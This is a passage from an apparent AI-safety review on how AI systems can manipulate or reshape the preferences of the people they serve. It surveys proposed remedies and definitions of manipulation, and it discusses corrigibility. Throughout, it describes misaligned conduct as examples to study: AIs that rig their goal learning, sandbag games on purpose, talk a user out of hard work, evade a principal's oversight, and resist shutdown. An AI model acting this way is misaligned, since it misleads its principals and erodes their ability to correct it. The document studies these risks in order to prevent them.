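| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of both saying banker or both saying doctor | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
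| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Settles the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choices can change the goal it should expect to end up with. For example, a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" asks her and scores 10 instead of 1. H's assistant would do something similar if it asked what fruit to buy only right after H walked past a display of pears.

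Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable process may accept a result that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the mother lives far away and visiting her takes one point off the score for either career. The child still makes the journey, because it leads to 9 points as a would-be banker, while asking the father leads to 1 point as a would-be doctor. But the journey lowers the score by a point under either standard, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor.

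If a process is unriggable, the agent can't shift the odds in favour of an easier goal, but it can still gain by influencing which goal it gets. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win while still playing the side the coin gives it. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% either way. But an agent that swaps the goals only has to lose on purpose. If it would normally beat its opponent 30% of the time, swapping raises its chance of success to nearly 100%.

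An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because the right goal is already a fact about the world and the agent can only discover it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the two properties are equivalent in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

They propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by having the goal depend on what the agent would have learned if it had not acted. H's assistant would then try to satisfy the wishes H would have expressed on Friday if the assistant had done nothing all week. Praising pears wouldn't change those wishes, so the assistant would gain nothing by it.

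Some preferences form only with someone else's help. An uninfluenceable learner can protect the preferences a person already has, but it can't help them form new ones. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher, and might stay undecided without the AI's help. The learner would conclude that Taylor has no preference and would have no reason to favor either career, even though Taylor would be glad to have been talked into one of them.

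### Shortening the horizon

A simpler way to discourage influence is to train the AI to count only rewards from the next few steps. Some researchers recommend such short horizons, others have found influence incentives even in systems trained to optimize a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon can remove an incentive. Carroll and colleagues argue that each view is right in some cases, because the horizon affects influence in several ways.

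The most direct effect of a limited horizon is that a system can't learn during training to carry out a plan that takes longer than that horizon. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's political views, a chatbot with a horizon of ten conversations won't learn how to do it. It also won't learn how to teach them something that takes 20 lessons.

The horizon also determines whether influencing someone increases the AI's total reward. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy theory so much that converting him increases the total only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for an AI that maximises real-time reward, as in Bob's case, and can permanently move a person from one of two possible states of mind to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the AI could get without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal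 policy includes the change.

The initial loss affects only how far ahead the AI has to look. Suppose that Bob can't change back once converted, and gives only 10.1 points per step instead of 100. The AI still loses 100 points at the first step by converting him, while leaving him alone would earn it 10 points at every step. Converting him therefore earns more in total after 1,102 steps, or about three years for an assistant that acts once a day. Even a tiny lasting advantage is enough if the AI looks far enough ahead.

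Clickbait reverses this order, with the gain first and the loss later. Suppose ordinary articles get 6 clicks a day, while a day of clickbait gets 9 but leaves the site with only 2 on every later day.

| Days counted | Ordinary articles | Clickbait on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 60 | 27 |

A recommender that optimizes only today's score will choose clickbait, but one that optimizes over two or more days won't. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score. Clickbait lowers it because readers who feel cheated stop clicking, but converting Bob doesn't, since he is then an enthusiastic user.

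With these numbers, a horizon of two steps would avoid both the clickbait and Bob's conversion. In general, though, someone would have to work out the right horizon for each kind of influence in each product, and there might not be one that avoids them all. Setting a short horizon also doesn't guarantee that the system has one, because the outer loop of population-based training can reward a learner for changes that benefit it later.

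### An AI that doesn't care either way

Even if these methods work perfectly and remove the AI's incentive to change what its principal wants, they give it no incentive to avoid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

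They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. A designer can show that something is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it, but showing that it is stable is much harder. On their simulated news site, users' tastes were unstable, since even random recommendations changed them.

Accidental influence could also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who is most interested in content that would also radicalise them. A recommender that considers only the user's current interests would keep recommending that content, and the user would become steadily more radical, even though the recommender gained nothing from the change.

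An indifferent AI also won't protect its principal's preferences from outside influence. The video app calculates as if the woman's tastes tomorrow will be the same whatever it does today. So if a rival app is making her angry, the first app gains nothing by warning her.

Indifference may also make an AI worse at explaining things. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, considers an AI that provides relevant information but has no stake in what people end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well. But he wants advanced AI to discover important truths, including some about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doubts that it could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. It would have to notice where people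 were confused and plan how to help them. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, that planning would also affect what they wanted.

A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, rather than to reach a particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still rejected it, the AI would stop there. This might work for many questions, but it requires being able to tell when someone has understood an argument they reject.

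### Charging for change

A penalty applies to accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, because it depends only on how far a person's preferences have moved from a baseline. The recommender study that compared shifts in taste with "safe shifts" used such a penalty. The constrained objective that never nudges Diana off the sofa is the strictest version, since it allows no departure from the baseline.

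Max Harms proposed a penalty in 2024 as part of an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. He scored a policy $\pi$ by

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\; P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Empowerment is how much the policy increases the principal's power to get what they value through their own actions, compared with a policy $\pi_0$ of doing nothing. $V$ is the principal's values, and $P(V \mid \pi)$ is the probability that they will hold each possible set of values under the policy. The similarity term, sim, is 1 when these probabilities are the same as if the AI had done nothing, and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. Harms included this term because an AI that maximised empowerment alone would change its principal's values whenever that made the principal more powerful.

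One similarity measure he mentions is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose that if the assistant does nothing, there is an 80% chance that H will prefer oranges on Friday and a 20% chance that H will prefer pears, and that a week of praising pears would reverse these figures. Then $D$ is about 0.83 and the similarity is about 0.44, so the campaign would have to make H's empowerment about 2.3 times as large to be worthwhile. A milder campaign that cut the chance of oranges from 80% to 70% would reduce the score by only about 3%. The formula therefore discourages changing H's values but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough increase in H's empowerment would outweigh the penalty.

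Harms called the formula a stopgap and listed several faults. It would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone if that might change their mind. If the AI had already changed someone's values, it might brainwash them back to the baseline. In 2025 he advised against using the formula at all, after finding that his measure of power could reward an AI for ruining the world. That error was in the empowerment part, so the similarity penalty could still be combined with another measure of usefulness, but the penalty's own faults would remain.

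### Facts, plans and pigs

Byrnes thinks Harms understates how bad the stopgap is. Even plain, true information can change what a person wants, so an AI that avoids changing people's wants might have to avoid informing them.

Harms replied that the penalty applies only to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not to the plans they make to get them. An AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that would change how much he cares about pigs. When an accident closed the road on his drive home from work, he took a detour, and he counts this as a change of plan because he still wanted to get home.

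Byrnes then added a note to his post saying his claim might be an overstatement. He still couldn't use the stopgap in his own work, because the distinction between values and plans is abstract and he has no good idea how to build it into the motives of a brain-like AI.

Harms's distinction covers most everyday information, but stories about pig farms remain a problem because they can be entirely true, and the listener may be glad to have heard them. Harms also made an exception for stories that the AI needs to counteract some other pressure and bring the listener closer to the baseline. So whether a story is acceptable would depend on where the listener would have ended up without the AI, not on whether the story is true or helps him think.

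Byrnes considers a different baseline, what people would eventually work out for themselves with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Pushing them towards those conclusions would count as advice, and pushing them away would count as manipulation. He thinks this is worth considering but has several doubts. People might go mad if they had infinite time, their reflection might not have a well-defined result, and we might not like the result. He also doesn't know what training would give an AI such an abstract aim.

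A commenter on Harms's proposal suggested comparing the AI's influence with that of the usual ways of carrying out an instruction. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy accepts the amount of influence that philosophy lessons usually have, so the AI should neither exceed that amount nor try to prevent any change of mind. Harms liked the idea but worried about how the AI would use its permitted influence. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that instils certain values in its principal. The AI could use all its permitted influence on the propagandist's behalf without exceeding the limit.

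### When nobody knows what would have happened without AI

"Without the AI" has a fairly clear meaning when one new system enters a world that otherwise stays the same. A platform can withhold its recommender from randomly chosen users and see how their tastes develop. Carroll and colleagues simply assume there is a policy of inaction to compare with.

The comparison is less clear once most people have AI assistants. If H's assistant did nothing, H would presumably replace it with one that worked, so the baseline would include the replacement's influence. Harms noticed that this can make the penalty counterproductive. If the replacement would have gradually brainwashed H, leaving H's values alone would count as a departure from the baseline, and the real assistant would have a reason to do the brainwashing itself. A critic pointed out a similar problem with influence from other people. If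 a propagandist would have won H over without the assistant, the penalty discourages the assistant from protecting H, even if H asks it to.

The designer could instead define the baseline as a world with no AI. But in that world H would have a different job, read different news and have friends with different opinions. Nobody can observe that world to check an estimate of what H would want in it, and the estimate would get worse every year. After 20 years, the penalty would give the AI an incentive to move H towards the estimated preferences of someone who had lived a different life.

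Harms proposed a much shorter comparison. He imagined an AI that has a tiny chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what H would value if the AI did nothing for the next minute, which is roughly what H values now. This AI could protect H from the propagandist, because it would no longer have to reproduce everything that would have happened to H over the years.

However, if the baseline restarts every minute, the assistant loses very little by changing preferences slowly. Reversing H's preference for oranges in one step reduces the similarity to 0.44. If the assistant makes the same change in 1,000 equal steps, and each step is compared only with the one before, the product of all 1,000 similarities is more than 0.999.

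## Telling manipulation from honest advice

A penalty on every change in what a person wants would discourage good teachers as well as propagandists. To discourage only the propagandists, a developer needs a definition of manipulation that leaves room for teaching, advice and argument. Three cases help to test the candidates:

- A patient knows that smoking kills people and has no plans to quit. His doctor shows him a photograph of a diseased lung, and he goes home wanting to stop.
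- A tutor teaches a 13-year-old girl who finds mathematics dull. He gives her puzzles that he thinks will hook her, without telling her why he chose them, and by the summer she does mathematics for fun.
- A shopkeeper asks an AI assistant to move ten years of accounts to a new system. The assistant would probably make mistakes and get a poor rating. It says, truthfully, that such moves sometimes lose data and that the old system still works, and the shopkeeper drops the idea.

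Most people would probably approve of the doctor and the tutor. The assistant resembles the travel chatbot that questioned users' plans when their bookings had failed. But everything the assistant says is true, and a good accountant might have said the same. A useful definition has to distinguish an assistant avoiding a hard job from an adviser who thinks the job is a bad idea.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

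Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026). One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers the imagined subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without thinking, but hardly anything that people actually do to one another. It would exclude guilt trips, for example, because someone who gives in to one has thought about it. None of the three cases would count as manipulation either.

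A looser version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, the doctor isn't manipulating the patient, who knows what the photograph is for. The assistant is manipulating the shopkeeper, who can't see that the difficulty of the job affects the advice. But the tutor may be manipulating the girl too, since she doesn't know why he chose those puzzles. The definition also leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss.

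Another version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The doctor would then be a manipulator, because her patient learns nothing new from the photograph. The encyclopedia's counterexamples are graphic images of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview, neither of which seems manipulative. We could reply that an appeal to emotion can be rational, but then we need a way to tell which appeals are rational.

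Noggle (1996) suggested in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that to manipulate people is to try to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This gives plausible answers in all three cases. Fear suits the prospect of lung cancer and enjoying mathematics isn't a mistake, so neither of those cases counts as manipulation. The assistant said nothing false, but if it made the shopkeeper dwell on a small risk, it misdirected his attention.

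It is difficult to decide whose standards should determine what counts as manipulation. In Noggle's 1996 version, someone manipulates by trying to cause a belief or feeling that they themselves regard as faulty. Other philosophers go by whether the belief or feeling really is faulty. The choice matters for trained systems. In its private reasoning, the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. If we took that reasoning at face value, the chatbot manipulated nobody by its own standards. Going by the facts avoids this conclusion, but then somebody has to know the facts, including how much worry a small risk of losing the accounts deserves.

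Pressure doesn't fit Noggle's 1996 definition well. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he didn't. He may have no false beliefs, since the doctor really would be upset. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" treats giving in to pressure as another kind of mistake, in which people act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no exact definition and is a cluster of features, such as hiddenness and the exploitation of weaknesses, most of which come in degrees.

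An assistant can't avoid influencing people altogether. A surgeon has to tell patients that 90% survive an operation or that 10% die, or at least say one of these first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear the survival rate. The encyclopedia argues that choosing a framing on purpose can still be manipulative, though some defenders of such influence say it can't be, since any description has a framing. It gives the example of a man on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. If he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes, the crowding doesn't excuse him.

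### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers wrote most of these definitions with people in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for what a definition would need if the manipulator were an AI that nobody had designed to manipulate. They identify four axes on which definitions differ:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
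- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

The three cases might score as follows.

| | Doctor | Tutor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Slight | Strong, if the parents pay for results | Strong, because it avoids a poor rating |
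| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it planned to avoid the job |
| Covertness | Low | Moderate | High |
| Harm | None | None | Depends on whether the move was worth making |

Only covertness clearly separates the assistant from the other two, and even that is a matter of degree. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. This would make nagging a kind of coercion, whereas the encyclopedia treats it as manipulation.

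It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. Users may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Researchers could ask users what they know, but users can be wrong about a system, and the question itself may prompt them to say that the system influenced them.

The other axes have problems too. A system may have an incentive to manipulate that it never acts on, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. A definition that ignores intent counts a harmful remark as manipulation even if the system tried it once, at random, while exploring. If a definition includes intent, researchers have to measure it, and they don't agree how. One approach is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

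Defining manipulation by harm requires estimating how the person would have fared without the influence, which brings back the difficulty of choosing a no-AI baseline. Under such a definition, whether the assistant counts as manipulative also depends on luck. If the move would have lost the shopkeeper's data, the assistant did him no harm by warning him against it, even if it would have given the same warning about a safe move.

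Michael Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't require a plan to mislead. He says manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to an algorithm that tests many app designs and keeps those that increase use. Training a chatbot on approval is similar, because it reinforces whatever remarks earned good ratings, whether or not they gave the user a reason for anything. The tutor, by contrast, wants the girl to see what is interesting about the puzzles.

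Some researchers have cautiously treated all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a system that chooses mathematics exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't try to change their beliefs. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

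### Asking the person

Perhaps influence counts as advice rather than manipulation when the person agrees to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommenders take the answer into account. The company could also ask people afterwards whether they approved of how they had changed. The researchers caution that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of these wishes, and that granting others may be unethical.

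The answers people give afterwards are poor evidence of whether they were manipulated or honestly advised, as with converted Bob. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person is, by definition, happy to have been brainwashed.

Asking for agreement beforehand is better, but the answer depends on how we describe the assistant. The shopkeeper would probably agree to an assistant that warns him about risky projects, but he wouldn't agree to one that talks him out of projects the assistant would find difficult. The same conversation fits both descriptions, so his consent means little unless he hears the real reason for the warning. The test is also awkward for the doctor, because a contented smoker might refuse to be frightened into quitting, and for the tutor, because the girl can't give informed agreement to acquiring a taste she can't yet imagine.

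A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that some cases are still clear, because people who consent to having someone change their minds are receiving guidance, therapy or coaching rather than being manipulated. Another replied that a fair number of people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel they were manipulated, even leaving out cults. When they consented, they were predicting, from what they knew of the therapist, that they would be glad of the changes. They weren't approving whatever the therapist might do.

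Since people's present answers can be mistaken, the test could instead be whether the influence moves them towards what they would conclude after ideal reflection, the baseline that Byrnes considered. The smoker would presumably conclude that he should quit. It is less clear whether the girl would come to enjoy mathematics just by thinking about it. As with the harm test, the assistant would count as an honest adviser whenever its excuse happened to be correct. Byrnes also asks whether an AI that followed this test would be corrigible, since it would answer to an imagined version of its principal.

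A commenter attributes another proposal to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Under this proposal, the AI consults many of a person's possible future selves instead of one ideal self. It takes an action only if those selves like it overall, including the selves who would exist if the AI had acted differently. All of them can question an honest AI. Suppose the system could show someone an advert so persuasive that they would want to fill the world with paperclips. The self who saw the advert would approve. Most of the others would not have seen it. They would learn from the honest AI what the advert would lead to and hate the idea, so the system wouldn't show it.

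This avoids relying on the approval of people the AI has already changed, but the result depends on how much each self counts. Suppose an AI could give a person experiences that change how much they care about cats relative to dogs. If equally strong experiences push in both directions, the average stays where the person started. But if one experience adds a point for cats and nothing pushes the other way, counting the selves who had it equally with those who didn't gives an average change of half a point. If the experience is strange and hard to arrange, perhaps the selves who had it should count for less. The tutor raises the same problem, because the selves who love mathematics and the selves who never learned any may disagree about the lessons.

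### How the change comes about

Two people can end up with the same new taste, one through manipulation and the other without it. Nora Ammann (2023) therefore looks at the process instead of the result in *Premise one* and the rest of the series *The Value Change Problem*. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls a change of values illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct the change and correct its course.

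Suppose three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears what it was. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A recommender shows Finley jazz video after jazz video until Finley becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, whatever we think of jazz. Finley's is in between, because Finley didn't seek the change but could have stopped watching.

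The doctor's patient can walk out or get a second opinion. The shopkeeper could also ask someone else, but he has no reason to, because he doesn't know the assistant was steering him. The girl is the hardest case, because her parents hired the tutor and she probably can't stop the lessons. Teaching children often fails a strict test of self-determination, so the account needs some further condition to permit it.

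On Ammann's account, an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in what people want nor prevent legitimate ones, so it shouldn't hold Alice to her first request about fast food if she changes her mind after thinking it over for a month. A drawback of the emphasis on process is that it would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

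A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a similar idea of legitimacy, based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, if you knew what you were going to believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. The principle has exceptions, since people expect to forget what they had for lunch and may get drunk or fall for a lie. Under this proposal, a change is illegitimate if the person wouldn't defer to it in advance. Many people know that heroin would make them want more heroin and don't treat that future want as a reason to try it. A smoker who learned that an honest talk with his doctor would make him want to quit might well start wanting to quit now. If the shopkeeper learned that he was about to abandon his plan, he would presumably ask why.

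The commenter presents this as convenient terminology and does not settle what makes a change legitimate. But the terminology suggests training an AI to predict where people's opinions would end up if they revised them in the slow ways they trust. The AI would then have a reason not to manipulate people, because manipulation would interfere with the process it was trying to predict.

### Limiting the change instead of defining manipulation

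In "Constructive Alignment", Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change people. They draw on research suggesting that people form preferences through interaction, including interaction with whoever asks about those preferences, and they don't try to separate influence from its absence. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and values. The smoker wants a cigarette now but perhaps also wants to see his children grow up, so quitting would reduce the conflict between his layers. Their framework therefore seems to allow the doctor's photograph.

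The rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate correctly rules out what the assistant does. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks the chance of losing data is 10%, when it is really 15%. After a conversation in which the assistant mentions only the failures, he thinks it is 60%. Every remark was true, but his error has grown from 5 percentage points to 45.

The limit on influence works less well for the tutor. Let $\theta_t$ be the girl's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the tutor's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the preferences that she should be expected to have under each, and limit both the gap and its sum:

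$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B.$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The first limit is meant to control how fast preferences change. But $\Delta(t)$ is the total gap so far, not the change since the last step, so the formula limits how far preferences move.

The second limit is stricter than it looks, because any lasting change will use up any budget if the period is long enough. Suppose the girl's liking for mathematics would stay at 2 out of 10 without lessons, and the tutor raises it by half a point a week for ten weeks. The weekly gaps add up to 27.5 by the end of the lessons, and the total then grows by 5 every week for as long as her liking stays at 7. With a budget $B$ of 100, the tutor breaks the limit in week 25, although he stopped teaching her in week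 10.

If the baseline were a human tutor, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education, an AI tutor's gap would be close to zero. But whoever chooses that baseline has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should be stricter for systems that personalise what they do and stay in people's lives.

### Whether a capable AI would share the concept

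In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the ordinary notion of manipulation may not correspond to anything precise, and so may not constrain an AI that understands people well.

He wants a precise notion because he is trying to design motives for brain-like AI. One would be concern for how people feel, and another would be something like a wish to respect their preferences and follow social norms. He worries that the first would slowly override the second. An AI that wanted people to be in constant bliss might never break a norm, but it might gradually shift the norms, without meaning to, until they permitted what it wanted.

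His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People intuitively treat someone's wants as having no earlier cause. When we find a cause, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases, the want seems less like the person's own.
2. We judge manipulation by tracing an action back to the will that started it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to Bob's will.
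3. In reality, every want has earlier causes, including biology and circumstances. The chain doesn't start with anyone's will.
4. A highly capable AI will probably end up with concepts that match the world. It will see people as systems that respond predictably to what happens to them, much as we see a pile of rocks that we are trying to balance.
5. The AI will plan with that model, which has no room for a will without causes. If its wish not to manipulate people depends on the idea of such a will, the wish may not affect its plans.

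Mistaken intuitions are often harmless. The moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but someone who sees it that way can still work at NASA, because engineers calculate trajectories from physics and ignore that impression. Byrnes expects that an AI would similarly plan its conversations with an accurate model of people and ignore the intuitive model, which includes the idea of manipulation.

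He also thinks that whether we call an interaction counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether we approve of it. People who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill freely and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI might do the same, sincerely believing it was giving helpful advice while it moved a society's norms towards its own goal.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. A commenter described deception, without mentioning free will, as telling someone falsehoods that predictably lead them to act for the teller's benefit. Noggle's norms for beliefs and emotions don't seem to need free will either. A teacher who can predict which wrong answer a pupil will give still knows that it is wrong. Similarly, an AI that could predict everything the shopkeeper does could still know that it had made him overestimate a risk.

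Byrnes replied that he had meant to raise a possibility. We can be confident that a word like "sock" refers to something we could in principle define precisely, but he thinks we shouldn't assume the same about "manipulation". His doubt is stronger for wants than for beliefs. There is a fact about how often moving accounts loses data, but there may be no fact about whether H should prefer oranges to pears. If so, the objection to a week of praising pears may depend largely on the feeling that the new preference isn't really H's own.

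One way to rescue that feeling is to define agency from the viewpoint of an observer with limited knowledge. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" applies when we can predict the result of someone's behaviour better than the steps that lead to it. For example, we may expect a chess grandmaster to win without knowing which moves they will play. Temperature is also a concept for limited observers, since someone who could track every particle wouldn't need it. Byrnes finds Vingean agency intriguing but doesn't think it helps, because if an AI brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he pursued them with a clever enough plan, he would still be an agent in this sense.

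### Caring whether the listener understands

A developer wouldn't need to define manipulation if the AI didn't care what people ended up wanting, but Byrnes thinks such an AI would explain things badly. A tutor who didn't care whether a student understood would have no reason to look for a better explanation. Byrnes wants an AI more like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps working out how to correct people's confusions.

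One commenter pointed out that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist behaves the same way, and that you may not be able to tell from the inside which of the two you are. So an AI's desire to make people understand is safe only if the AI is mostly right.

Another commenter would let AIs try to influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways. An AI could help people understand a question they had asked, but not plan around what they would do with the answer. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it could openly leave them a note about its concern, but it shouldn't slant its explanation to produce a better decision. Under a rule like this, the assistant could tell the shopkeeper that it might do the job badly, but it couldn't dwell on lost data to avoid doing it. The commenter accepts that this would make the AI's explanations somewhat less useful.

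### Whether minds already avoid manipulating themselves

In a reply to Byrnes, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to think that a precise notion of non-manipulation exists. He argues that a general intelligence solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. If someone wants to look nice this evening, for example, part of their mind might work on drying a wet sweater. That part could dry the sweater more effectively by taking over the attention of every other part, including the one concerned with looking nice. A mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't solve anything complicated. So a capable AI must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and there may be one natural way to do it. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't identify it.

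Byrnes doubts that people have such separate parts. He compares a mind to someone looking at a large painting, who focuses on one area while the rest, in the background, affects how they see it. This suggests to him only the usual approach, in which the AI keeps its supervisor's preferences in mind and drops any idea that would offend the supervisor. Wentworth replies that people often get caught up in a small goal and forget the larger one it was meant to serve.

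Other commenters suggested two ways the parts of a mind might coexist. Each part could receive a simplified problem with limited options, so that a part planning a trip to the shop could choose to turn left at the lights but not to brainwash the rest of the mind into wanting only to go shopping. Alternatively, the parts could learn to resist tricks until only ordinary argument, such as evidence and disagreement, could influence them, since a good reasoner wouldn't want to become immune to that.

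This comes close to defining legitimate influence as the kind a good reasoner would choose to stay open to. But people can't remove their own weaknesses as easily as a machine might, and the shopkeeper can't resist a trick he hasn't noticed.

The parts of a mind also have a simpler task than an AI adviser does, because the larger goal determines what each part is for, while people are still working out what they want. Byrnes makes a related point about the idea that an AI could learn what manipulation is by protecting its own goals. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to resist a change of goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation care about how they discover what they want, which is harder to specify.

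### Judging case by case

Perhaps nobody needs a precise definition of manipulation. One commenter agreed with Byrnes that no sharp line exists, but thought people could judge particular cases well enough. As in Herd's proposal, the principal's own idea of manipulation would set the rule, and the AI would report doubtful cases. In the commenter's example, an AI that is slightly too fond of pink ponies tells the principal that it plans to keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound appealing. The principal can then allow or forbid this.

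Another commenter expected that a sufficiently capable AI that wanted ponies would get round this arrangement. It could steer the principal away from asking the question, or arrange its behaviour in advance so that the honest answer sounded harmless. It might never do anything the principal would call manipulation at the time, even though the principal would have been appalled to hear the whole plan beforehand. The first commenter replied that an AI that cared most about following instructions would use its intelligence to apply the rule, not to evade it. The proposal therefore depends on the AI wanting to follow instructions more than it wants anything else.

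Byrnes's worry about shifting norms applies here too, because an AI's conversations could slowly change the human judgement that sets the standard.

People also need the right evidence to judge a case, and the assistant's conversation with the shopkeeper would show only a few sensible warnings. To find out whether the assistant was avoiding work, a developer could give it the same request hundreds of times, sometimes with working tools and sometimes with broken ones. Broken tools are a good reason for the assistant to say that it can't do the job, but not to advise against changing systems, since the shopkeeper could hire somebody else. If the assistant advised against the change 10% of the time with working tools and 60% of the time with broken ones, the difference would come from the tools rather than the shopkeeper's accounts.

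## Non-manipulation requirements for corrigible agents and deployed models

The ability to correct an AI offers little protection against manipulation if the AI can influence which corrections people want to make. If H notices that the assistant has spent a week praising pears, H can tell it to stop, even without a perfect definition of manipulation. But H will do this only if something seems wrong, and H won't see anything wrong after coming to love pears. A proposal for a corrigible AI therefore has to address this influence as well as keep the off switch working.

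### Four conditions and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term to AI research. In their definition, a corrigible agent does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
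- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

The ban on manipulation covers influence that leaves the off switch working. But the definition doesn't explain what manipulation is, and the word "attempt" limits the ban to deliberate influence, so a recommender that changes its users' tastes as a side effect would not violate it.

Soares and colleagues think that penalising manipulation would fail to enforce the ban. They consider an agent that maximises one goal but believes its programmers meant to give it another. The agent benefits if the programmers think the two goals are the same, because they will then leave it alone. A penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for unusual ways of changing their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the search finds nothing, the programmers have built a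 system that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. The same objection applies to penalties for moving people's preferences away from a baseline, because an AI that stood to gain from changing what people want would look for changes that the penalty didn't measure.

Making an agent unsure about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people by switching it off. It is learning what satisfies people, as the programmers intended, but it can also produce that satisfaction by changing them.

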